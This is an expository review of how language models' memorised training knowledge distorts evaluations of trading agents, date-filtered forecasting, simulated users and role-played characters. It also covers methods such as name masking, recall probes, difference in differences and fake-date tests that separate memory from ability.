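A better comparison gives an agent the same decision twice, once with the company's name and once without it. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) did this for 598 earnings announcements and 409 share-price drops of at least 3% after bad news. The events involved 56 large US companies and came from 2020, 2022 and 2026. Before an announcement, the agent could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out. Wang closed the position at the end of the day on which the market reacted, and measured the return relative to the market and after costs. For the version without names, Wang gave each company an alias and removed the dates. In both versions, Wang told the agent not to use anything it might remember about what happened next.

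None of the agents did significantly better than simple alternatives such as buying before every announcement, and many of them bought before nearly every one. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, bought before at least 589 of the 598 announcements in every version of the test. It also showed no sign of remembering past share prices in Wang's companion study, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026). In the test from *Profit Mirage*, which alters the agent's inputs, an agent like this would keep almost all its predictions even if it remembered nothing.

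Wang also asked GPT-5.6 Luna to predict whether each share would rise or fall, giving the model little more than the company's ticker (its stock-market code) and the dates. The model was right for 59.2% of the announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. If it remembered some of the pre-cutoff outcomes and guessed the rest at random, it remembered about 18% of them, since $0.18 + 0.82/2 = 0.59$.

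However, the gap between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Of the 598 announcements, 461 came before the cutoff and 137 after it, and the model was right on 57.9% overall. The gap divided by its standard error is

$$z = \frac{0.592 - 0.533}{\sqrt{0.579 \times 0.421 \times \left(\frac{1}{461} + \frac{1}{137}\right)}} \approx 1.2.$$

If the model were equally accurate in both periods, a gap at least this large would still appear about 22% of the time. For a six-point gap to be statistically significant, the test would need about 1,500 announcements, split between the periods in the same proportions. Random guessing would reach 59.2% accuracy on 461 announcements much less than once in a thousand tries, so the model had some useful information about the earlier announcements. But the test doesn't establish that this advantage ended at the cutoff.

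The companion study gives better evidence that the information came from memory. GPT-5.6 Luna's recollections of how individual shares moved in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its cutoff, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. But the model made little use of this memory. Adding company names did not improve its forecasts in the companion study, and in the earnings test its returns with and without names never differed by more than 7 basis points per announcement. Similarly, the coding models ranked C++ first for a trading platform and then wrote it in Python.

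### What a name added for the Gemini-based agent

An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash seemed to use what it remembered. The model's cutoff is January 2025. The announcements before the cutoff are from 2020 and 2022, and those after it are from 2026. The table gives results in basis points per announcement. The pre-cutoff figures for always buying are calculated from Wang's yearly results, and the last row also removes the effects of general market movements.

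| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always buying | +38 | −33 |
| Agent with names | +32.6 | −25.5 |
| Agent with names minus agent without names | +30.3 | −22.0 |

The agent's change from a gain of 32.6 to a loss of 25.5 is poor evidence of memory on its own, because the result of always buying changed even more. The last row is much more informative, since both versions of the agent received the same announcements. Before the cutoff, names added 30.3 basis points, with a 95% interval from 16.5 to 46.2. Wang made about a dozen such comparisons, but the result would remain significant after a correction for that number. However, it comes from a single run of one model, and names made little difference to the other three models that Wang tested on both sides of their cutoffs.

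The agent evidently used its memory despite being told not to. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge was available at a given date.

The evidence from the drops after bad news is more mixed. When it had the company names, the Gemini-based agent judged 368 of 385 drops to be too large. It bought after 96% of all the drops, so it earned about as much as it would have by buying every time. Names improved the selection of shares in six of eight comparisons, but the advantage didn't shrink after the cutoff for the agents that reasoned in several steps. The names may have helped simply by showing what kind of company it was.

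The effect of memory was clearer in the agent's warnings of further losses. In pairs of companies from the 2020 crash where only one had shares that soon fell another 10%, the agent gave that company the higher risk 73% of the time when it saw the companies' names and 57% of the time when it didn't.

### When general knowledge gets in the way

After the cutoff, the Gemini-based agent did 22 basis points worse with names than without them, although the 95% interval just includes zero. On the announcements from July 2026 onwards, it did 41 basis points worse, and that interval excludes zero. If names affected the agent only through memory, it should have done equally well with and without them after the cutoff.

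Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, distinguish two ways a company's name can distort how a model reads news. In look-ahead bias, the model knows what the share did straight after the news. In the *distraction effect*, its general knowledge of the company interferes with its reading. Their example is the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which is neutral. A model that remembers the poor results may call it bad news, while one that remembers only that Google did well in 2019 may call it good.

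Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5 judge about 311,000 headlines. Their simulated strategy bought shares after good news, bet on a fall after bad news and held each position for a day. They then repeated the test after replacing company and product names with "Blahblahblah". The table gives average daily returns in basis points. The training period ran from January 2015 to September 2021, and the later period ended in December 2022.

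| Headlines | Period | With names | Without names | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Training period | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.07 |
| Collected from the web | Later | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | Training period | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.02 |
| Thomson Reuters | Later | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.06 |

(The paper's text puts the difference for Thomson Reuters in the training period at 4.4 basis points, but that is the difference between the standard deviations. The averages differ by 3.1.)

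Names lowered returns in the training period for both sets of headlines. Look-ahead cannot explain this, because knowing the next day's price can only help a one-day trade. Let $L$ be the gain from look-ahead and $D$ the effect of distraction. For the web headlines, $L + D = 25.1 - 31.0 = -5.9$. Since $L$ cannot be negative, distraction must have lowered returns by at least 5.9 basis points a day, if the difference is real.

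GPT-3.5 was given a headline about Pfizer's plan to buy Allergan, another drug company, for $160 billion. It classified the news as bad for Allergan when the headline included the companies' names, but as good when Allergan's name was removed. Allergan's shares rose 6% the next day, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. The model may have been influenced by its knowledge of the collapse, which was misleading for a one-day trade.

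The results from the later period cannot be used to calculate $L$ reliably. The model could not know the future in that period, so any effect of names must be distraction. If $D$ were the same in both periods, subtracting the later effect from the earlier one would give $L = -3.1 + 6.1 = 3.0$ basis points for the Thomson Reuters headlines, but $-5.9 - 5.2 = -11.1$ for the web headlines, which is impossible. Either the distraction changed between the periods or the results are too noisy for the calculation. Glasserman and Lin think that most of the distraction in the training period came from general knowledge of the future, such as the fact that Google did well in 2019.

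Distraction should be worst for the companies that the model has read most about. In the training period, the companies that GPT-3.5 bet on were worth at least $35 billion on average, compared with $18 billion for the rest. The pattern continued in the later period, when look-ahead could not explain it.

GPT-3.5 is an old model that had probably memorized few daily prices, so the balance may be different for newer models. It also depends on the task. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which two ordinary models reached Sharpe ratios of 1.53 and 1.76, while a model trained only on earlier text reached 0.95. This suggests at least 54–62% of the ordinary models' apparent skill was genuine.

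### Outcomes that leak through the data

A test can give an agent information from the future even if the model remembers nothing. Suppose the stock market closes at 16:00, a company publishes its results at 16:05, and a backtest files the headline under that day. The agent can then trade at the closing price on news that had not yet been published. In Wang's companion study, a simple rule for trading on headlines earned 32.0 basis points per trade with this mistake. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when it could use each headline only after publication and had to trade at the next opening price. The timing error therefore raised returns by about as much as the Gemini-based agent's advantage from names.

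The same problem affects tests of general forecasting, in which researchers ask questions such as "Will an additional state join NATO before 2024?" after the answer is known. The agent is supposed to use only information from before a set date, and most of these tests enforce this with a search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked about 100 date-filtered pages per question for 393 questions on Google and 389 on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

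The leaks came about in several ways.

- A website first published in 2017 listed North Korean missile tests up to 2023, because its owners kept updating it.
- An article from 2016 contained nothing new itself, but a link beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

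To measure the effect on forecasts, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b a set of 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its cutoff, so it could not answer from memory. They used the *Brier score*, the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without any pages. Pages free of later information barely improved the score, to 0.242, while pages with major leaks improved it to 0.108.

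The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of leaks in an ordinary test. Every question had at least one page that gave away the answer, and the model received the leaking pages without the dozens of harmless ones that a search also returns. If leaks helped only on the 41% of questions with such a page, the average score would be about $0.41 \times 0.108 + 0.59 \times 0.244 = 0.19$. That is still a large improvement over 0.24, with no gain in forecasting skill. The model that made the forecasts also identified the leaks, and its severity ratings exactly matched those of human reviewers for 76% of a sample.

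### Clues in the search results and the questions

Removing every page with later information would not completely solve the problem, because today's search engines rank old pages according to what later became important. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agent could infer from such results that something important would happen there.

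The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a researcher in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100, and the agent knows that the question already has an answer, it can infer that the answer is no. A yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

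### Waiting for the answer

The safest test uses events that have not happened yet, because neither the training text nor the web can contain the outcome. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four agents with web search estimate 16 US economic figures every hour until the government or another organisation published them. Over six months, the best agent, based on GPT-5, did about as well overall as the consensus of professional economists. When the researchers let the agents continue for five days after publication, the agents' estimates jumped to the official figures, so a test that started a few days late would have measured their ability to look up the answer.

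Live tests also have weaknesses. An agent can copy human forecasts that it finds online, although Zhao and colleagues ran three checks for copying and found no evidence of it. Researchers also cannot repeat a live test with a newer model under the same conditions.

Researchers can get results sooner by testing a model on past events from after its cutoff, but the stated cutoff may be wrong. GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, though it might have guessed from earlier reports. They regard the model's release date as a safer limit, as long as nobody has since added newer facts to its instructions.

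A test that starts at the model's release date covers few events. An agent that is right 55% of the time needs about 385 announcements before its record can be distinguished from random guessing. Wang's 56 companies make about 224 announcements a year, so the test would take more than 20 months. The developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

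## Agents that simulate people who know less

Excess knowledge also causes trouble when an agent plays the part of a person, because nearly everyone knows far less than the model.

### Why researchers simulate people

Companies need users to test shopping sites and chatbots, but real users take time and money. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) describes how simulated users let a developer repeat the same test on every version of a system, ask what-if questions, and generate training data where real data are scarce or private. Social scientists give models the backgrounds of real survey respondents and ask how such people would vote. Test publishers want to know how hard a question is without costly trials on pupils. Fans talk to simulated characters from novels, and a reader halfway through a series doesn't want the character to reveal the ending.

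In all these cases the agent has to reproduce what people don't know as well as what they do. A simulated customer that already knows where a website's "cancel" button is can't show that real customers will struggle to find it.

### Films that the model already knows

The survey of autonomous agents by Wang and colleagues includes the example of a model simulating a filmgoer. A real viewer might have only a title, a poster and a short description. The model may have read the plot and the reviews, so it can pick the film that turned out to be good when the person it is simulating would have picked the one with the better poster. A developer who tested a recommendation system on such simulated viewers would get a false idea of what makes people click.

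Models also know some of the standard research data on films. MovieLens-1M contains about a million ratings of 3,883 films by 6,040 people. *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* (Di Palma, Merra and colleagues, 2025) found that 17% and 22% of the papers at two major conferences in 2024 used it. Each film in the dataset has an identification number. Given a number and asked for the title, GPT-4o was right for 81% of the films, GPT-3.5 Turbo for 60% and Llama-3.1-405B for 15%. The identification numbers mean little outside MovieLens, so GPT-4o almost certainly saw the list in training.

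The evidence that models memorised the users and their ratings is weaker. Di Palma and colleagues report that GPT-4o recovered 17% of the user profiles and 9% of the interactions, but that the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B recovered 11% of the profiles and only 2% of the film titles. It would be odd for a model to memorise more of the profiles than of the titles. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search for better prompts for a Llama model of the same size. With these prompts, the model recovered up to 18% of the film records but less than 0.1% of the profiles and ratings.

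Memorised ratings would matter most for a test of recommendations, because the model could recall the answers. But a simulation of a viewer who isn't supposed to know the films goes wrong even if the model only recognises them. Colacicco and colleagues found that a probe of the small model's activations could tell real titles from invented ones, such as "Storymanji", with 92% accuracy. They point out that this may show only that the model recognises real films, not that it memorised the dataset.

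### A neighbour with a famous name

*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town of 25 characters. The software gave each character only its own memories and a map of the places it knew. When the researchers interviewed a character called Yuriko about her neighbour, Adam Smith, she described him as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*, a book by his 18th-century namesake.

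The harness controlled what reached each character's context, but the model's weights still contained information about the famous Adam Smith. General knowledge also overrode local facts in other cases. The college bathroom was for one person, but some characters assumed it held several, as dormitory bathrooms usually do, and walked in while it was occupied.

Inventions were rare, with only 6 false answers out of 453 about whether one character knew another. The mistake about Adam Smith stands out because he is so famous. If the neighbour had shared his name with someone obscure, the same kind of error could have passed for an ordinary detail.

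### Characters fixed at one point in a story

Novels make such errors measurable because the book determines what a character knows at each moment. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,895 interview questions for 14 characters from four series, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*, and each question places the character at a particular moment.

- **Future events.** The character should not know about these. For example, an interviewer asks Harry in his first school year who his wife is.
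- **Events the character missed.** Hermione should not claim to have seen Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak.
- **Events the character witnessed.** Ron was there, so he should remember it.
- **Other past facts.** The character should know these, and should correct false premises, such as a question about how Harry joined Slytherin, a house he never belonged to.

The prompt included an instruction to mention nothing from after the chosen moment. GPT-4 Turbo then graded the answers using a note on what the character could know. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's answers to a sample of 600 questions that were consistent with the character's knowledge.

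| Help given to GPT-4o | Future | Missed | Witnessed | Other past facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 46% | 74% | 90% | 65.5% |
| Passages from before the chosen moment | 51% | 74% | 92% | 74.5% |
| Checks of time and presence | 94.5% | 84% | 83% | 68.5% |
| Passages and checks | 95.5% | 89% | 86% | 79.5% |

With instructions alone, GPT-4o got more than half of the questions about future events wrong. Giving it only early passages barely helped, since the rest of the story was still in its weights. Passages from the whole series lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on future events from 46.5% to 33.5%.

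The checks worked much better, though they made some characters deny things they had witnessed. In a separate step, the same model worked out when the event happened and, if it was in the past, whether the character was present. The software then added a warning to the role-playing prompt if needed. So GPT-4o could usually place an event in the story but failed to use that knowledge while playing the character. Similarly, other agents judged a search tool useless but called it again.

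These error rates may overstate how often models spontaneously reveal the plot. Half of the sampled questions about the future already described the event, as in "Tell me your feelings when…", so a model could fail just by accepting the premise. GPT-4o is also an old model.

Later tests measure separately whether a model recognises the boundary of a character's knowledge and whether it keeps to it. *CHARM* (2026) uses two kinds of questions about historical characters and modern concepts: direct questions about whether a concept lies outside the character's knowledge, and factual questions about the same concept that don't mention the boundary. The TimeChara results suggest that keeping to the boundary is harder than recognising it.

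*Staying In Character* (2026) has 4,386 multiple-choice questions from eight novels. For 1,944 of them, the correct choice is "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge", because the character wouldn't know the answer. A model that always chose this option would score 44% overall, so its score on these questions means little without its score on the questions the character could answer. The test is probably easier than free conversation, because the option to decline reminds the model that the character might not know.

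Characters can use knowledge they shouldn't have without stating it. For example, a traveller unaware of an ambush might still take the longer road. *ArcANE* (2026) therefore examines how a character behaves at set points in a story. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) examines whether characters use facts that the context marks as hidden from them, in either their speech or their choices. It reports that small changes in formatting determine whether a model avoids using those facts. A harness can avoid that risk by leaving the hidden facts out of the context.

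### Pupils who read too well

Children differ from models in both what they know and how well they read. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones on a reading test. They chose this setting because it clearly limits the simulated pupil to answers that depend on a given text and to the developmental stage of a typical 10- or 11-year-old.

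The data consisted of 71,789 answers by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, covering 750 questions on 156 texts. The researchers split the classes in half. One half was the target for the simulations, and comparing it with the other half showed how closely two groups of real pupils resemble each other. Each simulated pupil answered the same questions as one pupil in the target half.

The basic prompt told the model to answer as a typical pupil of that age, who "may not always answer correctly". To compare the spread of scores, Balog and Bakken used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

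$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of real pupils whose scores fall in band $i$, $Q_i$ is the share of simulated pupils in that band, and $M_i$ is the average of the two. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The last column of the table shows how closely the difficulty of each question for the simulated pupils matched its difficulty for the real pupils, where 1 is a perfect match.

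| Who answered | Gap from real average | Divergence | Match in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of the real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.006 | 0.90 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.518 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, basic prompt | 28.5 points | 0.713 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, basic prompt | 29.8 points | 0.773 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, four facts | 3.1 points | 0.086 | 0.30 |
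| Gemini 3.7 Flash, four facts | 9.1 points | 0.120 | 0.24 |

The real pupils in the target half averaged 68.7%, while all six models scored between 95.6% and 98.5% with the basic prompt. Random guessing produced a more realistic spread of scores than any of the models did. The more capable Gemini model was less realistic because the prompt did little to weaken its reading. It answered even more questions correctly, so its simulated pupils' scores clustered more tightly near full marks. Writing the prompt in Norwegian made little difference to the two models tested with it.

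The rows marked "four facts" show a design that Balog and Bakken call the Cognitively Bounded User Simulator. The model first reads the text and notes at most four facts, without seeing the question. The software then removes the text, and the model has to answer from its notes. The limit of four comes from psychological research suggesting that adults can hold about four items in working memory and children no more. In another version, the model sees the question first and notes two facts. That version helped much less, leaving Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 23.8 points from the real average, presumably because the model usually noted the right facts.

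The four-fact limit greatly improved the spread of scores, but a much cruder method did almost as well. Randomly turning some of Flash-Lite's correct ordinary answers into errors, until the average matched that of the real pupils, reduced the divergence to 0.093, compared with 0.086 for the four-fact limit. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from lowering the average. Telling Flash-Lite to get only 65–70% of questions right also worked fairly well, with a divergence of 0.106, although the same instruction had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B. The four-fact limit has the advantage of not requiring the real pupils' scores in advance.

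None of the methods was good at showing which questions children find hard. The two-fact version did best for Flash-Lite, with a match of 0.45, but random guessing reached 0.41. Random guessing probably does this well because both guessers and children struggle with questions that require ticking exactly the right set of boxes. A test publisher would learn little from these simulated pupils about which questions are too hard.

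### Three different faults

A simulated person can know too much, reason too well, or differ too little from the other simulated people. Limiting knowledge helps with some of these faults more than others.

| Fault | Example | Effect of limiting knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing too much | A viewer already knows a film's plot | Cures it, if the limit covers the weights as well as the context |
| Reasoning too well | A pupil draws an inference that most children miss | Lowers the score, but for a different reason |
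| Varying too little | A thousand voters give nearly the same answer | Helps only if different people know different things |

The four-fact design makes the model fail by withholding some of the facts, whereas a child can have every relevant fact on the page and fail to connect them. The model can therefore get the same average score as the pupils but make mistakes on different questions, which fits the poor match in difficulty. Balog and Bakken claim only that restricting information brings the results closer to those of real pupils, not that their design reproduces how a child reads.

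The design also gives every simulated pupil the same memory limit. Chance alone can make such a population look varied. The real pupils answered about 30 questions each, so identical pupils with a 69% chance on every question would have scores with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{30}} \approx 0.08,$$

or 8 percentage points. But real pupils who do badly on one text tend to do badly on the next, and identical simulated pupils would not. Giving the simulated pupils different memory limits might therefore make them more realistic.

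### Too little variation

The same problem affects simulated voters and consumers. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that models tend to behave like an "average persona". In a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose other numbers much less often than people did. The researchers also reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which compared their results with human data or earlier findings. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variation, and seven of those nine found less variation than among people.

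When people influence each other, a simulation can get the average person right and still predict the wrong outcome. In threshold models, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, each person joins a protest once a certain number of others have joined. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0 through 9. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and eventually all ten join. If all ten instead had the average threshold of 4.5, nobody would start the protest.

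Wu and colleagues trace the lack of variation to pre-training, which they think favours common expressions over rare ones. That explanation is probably incomplete, because a model predicts text best when the probability it gives rare answers matches how often they occur. Low temperature settings and post-training could both narrow the range of answers. *Generative Agents* suggests that post-training may have made its characters too polite and cooperative. One character, Isabella, rarely rejected other characters' ideas for her party, even when they didn't suit her, and eventually said she was interested in English literature.

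Hiding the same facts from every simulated person can't restore this variety, but giving them different information may help, since voters who have read different news should disagree more. Describing each person in detail is a less reliable way to add variety. Wu and colleagues discuss a study by Bisbee and colleagues in which ChatGPT imitated respondents to a US election survey. Its answers were close to the real averages but varied too little, and statistical analysis of them sometimes led to the opposite conclusion from the real survey.

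### Using simulations within limits

Supporters argue that imperfect simulations are still useful because studies with people are slow, expensive and sometimes risky. Wu and colleagues accept claims about broad patterns in a group when the simulated group's average behaviour matches that of people. They advise caution about exact proportions and warn against reading meaning into any one simulated person's path. *Generative Agents* recommends simulations for early design work and for testing theories that would be risky to test on people, but never as a substitute for real participants.

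Critics doubt that even the broad patterns are reliable. Wu and colleagues cite one study in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were unusually forgiving in repeated games of cooperation, and another in which models refused to cooperate again after a single betrayal. Llama 3 was more exploitative than its predecessor. A researcher who used only one of these models could confidently draw a conclusion about human cooperation that results from another model would contradict. A simulation that matches a past election result is also weak evidence, because the model may have memorised the result, as trading agents may have memorised share prices.

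Stating the limits of a simulation only partly answers the critics, because a researcher still needs human data to show that a result falls within those limits, and the simulation was supposed to reduce the need for such data. This is less of a problem when one set of human data can validate many later simulations, as long as the model and the task stay similar.

Developers can also use a biased simulation if they know the direction of the bias. A simulated customer with too much knowledge will usually find a website easier to use than a real newcomer would. If the simulated customer gets lost, the site probably needs work, but if it finds its way, the developer learns little about how newcomers will do. Similarly, if a simulated pupil gets 98% of questions right, the ones it misses may be badly worded.

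## Tests that separate memory from ability

A single score can't show how much of a model's success comes from memory. Suppose a model remembers a share $r$ of the answers in a test and can work out a share $q$ of the rest. Its score is

$$r + (1-r)\,q.$$

A score of 70% could come from a model that has memorized none of the answers and solves 70% of the problems, or from one that has memorized half the answers and solves 40% of the rest. On new problems, the first model would still score 70%, but the second would score 40%. To tell them apart, a tester has to measure recall separately or change the problems so that recall no longer helps.

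### Asking for the outcome without the evidence

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, which they revised in June 2026, measured recall by asking a model for an outcome without giving it anything to reason from. Their prompt contains only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asks whether the share price went up or down that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers read off the probability of each word and add the first two:

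$$R = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down}).$$

A value near 1 means that the model commits to a direction, and a value near 0 means that it declines.

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares traded about 318% higher. Given only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". In a backtest, the same model could label the loan headline good news and be credited with a forecast, even if it was recalling the rise.

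$R$ measures how strongly a model commits to a direction, so confident guesses would also score high. Gao and colleagues checked whether the direction the model leaned towards matched the shares' actual movement. The two matched in the half of cases with the highest $R$, but not in the other half.

A model can also remember an outcome without using it, as GPT-5.6 Luna did when it forecast share prices. To test for use, Gao and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B judge 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. They then fitted the next day's return $y$, in percentage points, to the forecast $F$ and the recall measure $R$, with adjustments for the company and the date:

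$$y = \beta_1 F + \beta_2 R + \beta_3\,(F \times R) + \dots$$

The last term is an *interaction*, which lets the effect of the forecast depend on recall. The effect of a one-step better forecast is $\beta_1 + \beta_3 R$. The estimates were $\beta_1 = 0.141$ and $\beta_3 = 0.162$, so the effect was 0.141 points when the model recalled nothing ($R = 0$) and 0.303 points when it was fully confident that it recalled the outcome ($R = 1$). One standard deviation more recall (about 0.41) raised the effect by 0.067 points, about 32% of the average effect of 0.21. The corresponding increase was about 12% when the model predicted companies' investment spending from earnings calls.

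If memory causes this pattern, the pattern should disappear for dates after the training cutoff, because the model can't have read those outcomes. Llama-3.3-70B's cutoff is December 2023. In 7,806 queries about dates in 2024, $R$ never reached 0.0001, and the interaction was no longer statistically significant. The fall in $R$ is more informative than the loss of significance. Because $R$ was almost exactly zero in every case, the regression could not estimate how the forecast's effect changes with recall, so the interaction would probably not have been significant whatever the cause.

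The 32% could therefore have another explanation. A model remembers the days with the most press coverage best, and share prices may also react more strongly to headlines on those days. Average recall peaked in 2020, the year of the pandemic crash. Forecasts could thus look better on well-remembered days even if the model did not use its memory.

Two models with different cutoffs could settle this. The tester would take events that happened between the two cutoffs, use the newer model to identify which ones are memorable, and score the older model's forecasts. If the older model also does better on the memorable events than on the others, the memorable events are easier to forecast even without memory of them.

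### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Comparing scores before and after the cutoff can mislead because one period may be harder than the other. In Gao and colleagues' data, a one-step better forecast was associated with a return 0.21 points higher before the cutoff and 0.44 points higher after it. Prices probably reacted more strongly to the headlines in the later sample, which would explain the increase without any improvement in the model's forecasting. If the figure had been higher before the cutoff instead, the difference would have looked like evidence of memory.

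*Masking* removes names, dates and other clues, as in the earnings test. It avoids this problem because both versions of a case come from the same period. But names affect an agent in other ways. In 38 of the 43 pairs of trading runs that Wang compared, the agent that saw real names took on more market exposure, which raises returns in a rising market even if the agent remembers nothing about individual shares.

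The solution is to measure the gap between named and masked versions separately for cases from before and after the cutoff. The success rates below are invented.

| | Named | Masked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| After the cutoff | 57% | 53% | 4 points |

The score on named cases falls by 13 points at the cutoff. But the score on masked cases falls too, by 5 points, which suggests that the later cases are harder. Names add 12 points before the cutoff, but they still add 4 points after it, when the model has no outcomes to remember. That leaves

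$$(70 - 58) - (57 - 53) = 8 \text{ points}$$

for memory. Statisticians call this method *difference in differences*.

Comparing the effect of names before and after the cutoff isolates memory only if the other effects of names are the same in both periods. For the Gemini-based trading agent, names added 30 basis points before the cutoff and subtracted 22 after it, so the estimated effect of memory would be 52 basis points. That estimate is right only if distraction by names would also have subtracted 22 basis points before the cutoff, and Glasserman and Lin's results suggest that this distraction may change over time.

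The method also assumes that masking stops the model from recognising the cases. If the model still recognises a quarter of the masked cases and remembers their outcomes, the 8 points reflect only three quarters of the effect of memory, and the full effect would be about 10.7 points.

Finally, the method requires many cases. If each of the four rates is based on 400 separate cases, each has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The final estimate then has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so an effect of 8 points would not be statistically significant. Using the same cases in named and masked form reduces the error, because case difficulty then affects both rates alike.

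### Altered tasks and invented worlds

Another test alters a familiar task so that the remembered answer is wrong. For example, 45 + 38 is 83 in ordinary arithmetic but 84 in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. A model that understands addition can adapt, while one that mostly recalls familiar sums will tend to write 83. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used changes of this kind and found that GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse on the altered tasks, although they still solved some of them.

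*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) measures memorisation by making small changes to logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie, then testing the model again. Lee and colleagues' altered Minecraft rules work in much the same way.

A lower score on an altered task doesn't prove that the model was reciting memorised answers. Most people can add, but they would be slower and less accurate in base 9 because they have never practised it. A tester can at least check that the model understands the new rule, for instance by asking it to count in base 9.

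Tests set in invented worlds don't require the model to follow an unfamiliar rule. *SynthWorlds* (2025) builds two matching collections of text, one about real people and places and one with invented names but the same connections between facts. Finding where a film's director was born takes the same two steps in both, but the model can skip them in the real-world collection if it remembers the answer. Models did worse in the invented world even when they could search it or read the relevant pages.

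This suggests that parametric knowledge, besides supplying missing facts, may help a model choose what to search for or notice that a page is about the wrong person. An agent's score on public information could therefore overstate how well it will do with a company's private files, even if it can search them all.

An invented version of a task has to remove enough clues that the model can't rely on what it already knows. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) had a language model use only a few example runs to write programs that predict how environments such as MiniGrid respond to actions. The programs got worse as the researchers withheld meaningful information about the environment, but replacing only the class names in the supplied code with generic ones had no detectable effect. A tester who had changed only those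 names might have wrongly concluded that prior knowledge didn't matter.

### Changing only the date

Many backtests tell the model to ignore everything it knows about events after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a simple way to check whether a model follows this instruction. They give it the US interest rate, inflation and economic growth, and ask for a forecast one year ahead.

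One version of the prompt gives today's date as 15 May 2005 and tells the model not to use any knowledge from after 15 May 2002, apart from the figures supplied. The other version has the same figures and restriction but gives today's date as 15 February 2030. A model that followed the restriction should make the same forecasts in both cases.

Eliseev and Seleznev tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. All three models failed the test for all three economic indicators. The differences between versions were largest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. When given figures from November 2008 with the real date, the models usually concluded that a recession was starting and made lower forecasts. When the same figures were dated 2030, they treated rising inflation as the bigger danger.

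The models might react to a date regardless of what they know about it. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the forbidden period to after August 2025, close to the models' release, and tried fake dates up to 2035. Most forecasts changed much less than they had between real and fake dates. Exceptions included Qwen3's growth forecasts, which varied with the month.

The results show that the instruction didn't work, but they don't show that the models mainly used the outcomes they were supposed to predict. The forbidden period included the three years before each forecast, which a forecaster at the time would have known about. Kimi-K2 often mentioned events from those years, while the researchers found few direct references to later events in the answers they read.

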